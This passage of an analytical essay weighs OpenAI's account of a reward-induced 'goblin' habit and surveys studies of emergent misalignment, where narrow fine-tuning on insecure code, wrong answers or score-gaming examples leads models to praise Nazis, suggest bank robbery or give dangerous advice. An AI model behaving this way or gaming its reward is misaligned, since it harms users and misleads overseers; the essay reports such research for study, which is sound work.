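The rises, the shares and the audit result are measurements, though nobody outside OpenAI has checked them. The spread from the Nerdy personality and the loop through reused data are inferences from these measurements.

The measurements are hard to interpret without base rates. A 175% rise could take the word "goblin" from 4 responses in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. The published shares allow a rough upper limit. If every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin once, those mentions would equal 2.5% of all responses, and total mentions would be 3.75 per 100 responses. Outside the Nerdy personality, the limit would be about 1.3 mentions per 100 responses. The true rates were probably far lower.

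OpenAI also gives neither the number of datasets behind the audit figure nor the size of the difference in scores. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result at least that high would occur about once in 75 audits. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

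Even if the reward did score answers that mention goblins higher, the word itself may not have been the cause. Those answers are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the goblin in each answer with something ordinary and scoring the answer again. The earlier experiments with sums also showed that a trigger's effect depends on its initial frequency and its conditional advantage, and OpenAI published neither for creature words.

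Equal proportional rises can make a habit look more general than it is. If mentions of creatures rise from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 with the Nerdy instructions, and from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without them, both rates have quadrupled, but mentions are still 100 times as frequent with the instructions. The parallel rise suggests a common cause, but another reward in the same training run might also have favoured mentions of creatures. OpenAI does not report a run without the Nerdy reward that would rule this out.

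GPT-5.5 gives the best support for the claim that the fault spread, since it mentioned creatures more often and had no Nerdy personality. It remains uncertain whether the fault spread through reused data. "Many" examples in a large collection could still be a tiny share, and the bound on data feedback depends on that share. OpenAI also does not report training the same model without those examples.

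Mentions dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that does not show that the model had changed. The personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would cut the total by about that much even if the model behaved exactly as before. A better test of the remedy would be a model trained from the start without the reward and the creature-filled examples, but OpenAI does not describe such a model in its account.

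### How the choice of cases limits the evidence

These cases cannot show how often a small fault in training becomes a large one. OpenAI investigated behaviour that people had already noticed, then chose what to publish. A reward that slightly favoured a particular word and had no visible effect would not have led to an investigation.

The Nerdy audit could have supplied part of the missing comparison, but OpenAI lists only the words that spread and omits those that the reward favoured but that stayed rare. Half a dozen tics would mean that such preferences are dangerous if the reward favoured few other words, but that growth is the exception if it favoured a thousand.

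Developers are also more likely to report conspicuous faults. If "goblin" goes from appearing in 1 response in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it becomes 100 times as common, and people notice. The same number of additional uses of "important" might raise it from 20% of responses to 20.1%, which nobody would notice. A fault that makes medical advice slightly worse could be even harder to spot, because each answer might look reasonable.

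All three accounts also come from one company, which has reasons to explain faults that its users are already discussing. Other developers may have had more or fewer such faults.

### Whether narrow training spreads

Controlled experiments can test whether a behaviour trained in one setting spreads to others. In the best-known one, Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws that the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect is stronger than in the goblin case, where the same habit appeared in new settings, because here the model also acquired different and worse behaviours.

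Wrong answers without security flaws can have a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every model trained on wrong answers gave such responses, and none trained on correct answers did. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

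Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. This matters for the goblin case because the behaviour spread even though a reward gives a model much less information than a complete example to imitate. But rewarding wrong answers is a much larger fault than a slight preference for a word.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model processes text by morally dubious characters, and called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its first training texts, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character that would give them, along with that character's other behaviours. On this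 account, a reward for playful answers could strengthen a whimsical character who mentions goblins, although nobody has tested this.

### How wrong the answers were

Most of these experiments used datasets in which every answer was wrong, so they don't show what a few mistakes would do. Chen and co-authors (2025) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. They found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined to evil, even though wrong mathematics contains no harmful advice.

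Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, extended that work by varying how wrong the answers were. They sorted wrong solutions to school mathematics problems into five levels of error and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mild solution was correct until the last step and then gave 110, while an extreme one contained several misread quantities and gave 240. After training on the mildest level, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and after the most extreme, more than 60% were. Trivia, cooking and sports showed the same trend.

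All the answers were wrong even at the mildest level, so the experiment varied the size of the errors and not their proportion. Ordinary labelling mistakes are more like the mild level than the extreme one, because labellers' mistakes usually look plausible.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the trend to a conflict with what the model already represents as true. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones more probability in multiple-choice questions. In a second experiment, they taught the model single false facts using two datasets, one produced from instructions to assert the fact and the other from a description of a world in which it was true. The second dataset produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, and the model also came to represent those facts more fully as true. The datasets also differed in wording, so the experiment does not isolate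 belief as the cause.

Wang and colleagues found a different trend, with subtly wrong training answers producing slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. They scored absurd or satirical responses as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of these responses, which may explain part of this trend.

### The share of wrong answers needed

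Several researchers have mixed right and wrong answers in known proportions. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) did this with GPT-4o in four fields in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% wrong data, but their results show noticeable moral effects only above 75%, so the paper deserves little weight. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure programs with ordinary helpful conversations, and recipes for poisonous fish dishes with recipes for harmless dishes without fish. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on ordinary questions.

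| Wrong training data | Share that was wrong | Misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, mixed with secure code (Wang and colleagues) | 75% | Mild |
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | Present |
| Finance, health and law (Ouyang and colleagues) | More than 75% | Noticeable |
| Insecure code, mixed with ordinary conversations (Dubiński and colleagues) | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% |
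| Poisonous fish recipes (Dubiński and colleagues) | Up to 30% | 0% |

Bad behaviour did not visibly spread to ordinary questions in any of these experiments when a few per cent of the training answers were wrong. The two experiments with code probably gave sharply different results because they used different good examples. Unlike secure code, ordinary conversations directly teach a model how to behave outside programming.

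Low scores can hide an effect that appears only in some settings. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions with instructions to format the answer as Python code, GPT-4o trained with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment remained at 5% insecure code. The model trained with 20% poisonous recipes answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

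Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Neither result shows that a 5% fault will grow later, but both show that wrong data can affect a model that still gets a clean score on ordinary questions.

### How far these results support the claim about goblins

The experiment closest to the Nerdy case gives little evidence that bad behaviour trained under one prompt spreads beyond it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 17 mixtures of good and bad examples, from no bad examples to only bad ones. The bad examples gamed the scoring of a task, and all carried a special prompt that presented this as acceptable. The good examples carried an ordinary assistant prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, between 3.2% and 5.9% of answers were misaligned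 in every run. Without any prompt, the average stayed between 3% and 5% whatever the share of bad examples, including zero. The bad behaviour therefore caused no detectable rise in misalignment outside its own prompt. These figures do not show whether the gaming itself spread, which would be a closer parallel to the goblins.

Emergent misalignment also varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and finds that stopping training early usually prevents it. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced high rates in a model with 27 billion weights, so the effect is not confined to the largest models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn that measured rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off, and can count a loss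 of ability as misalignment.

The form of the training data matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the relevant internal features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. If this holds more widely, model-written answers in fine-tuning data, where OpenAI also found its goblins, are a greater risk than stray web pages.

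Researchers also disagree about how easily further training removes a fault. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to almost zero by fine-tuning on 120 secure programs. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in the length of answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations, but the misalignment still returned when a prompt resembled the code. A developer who filters out goblins and then tests only ordinary conversations could similarly miss a fault that appears when prompts resemble the original training data.

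The experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible without confirming it. Narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere, but the effect is usually strongest in settings that resemble the training, which fits the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. OpenAI could find out whether a slight preference in one reward was enough to make goblins appear in ordinary answers by training the same model twice, with and without that reward, and counting the mentions of goblins in each version's answers.
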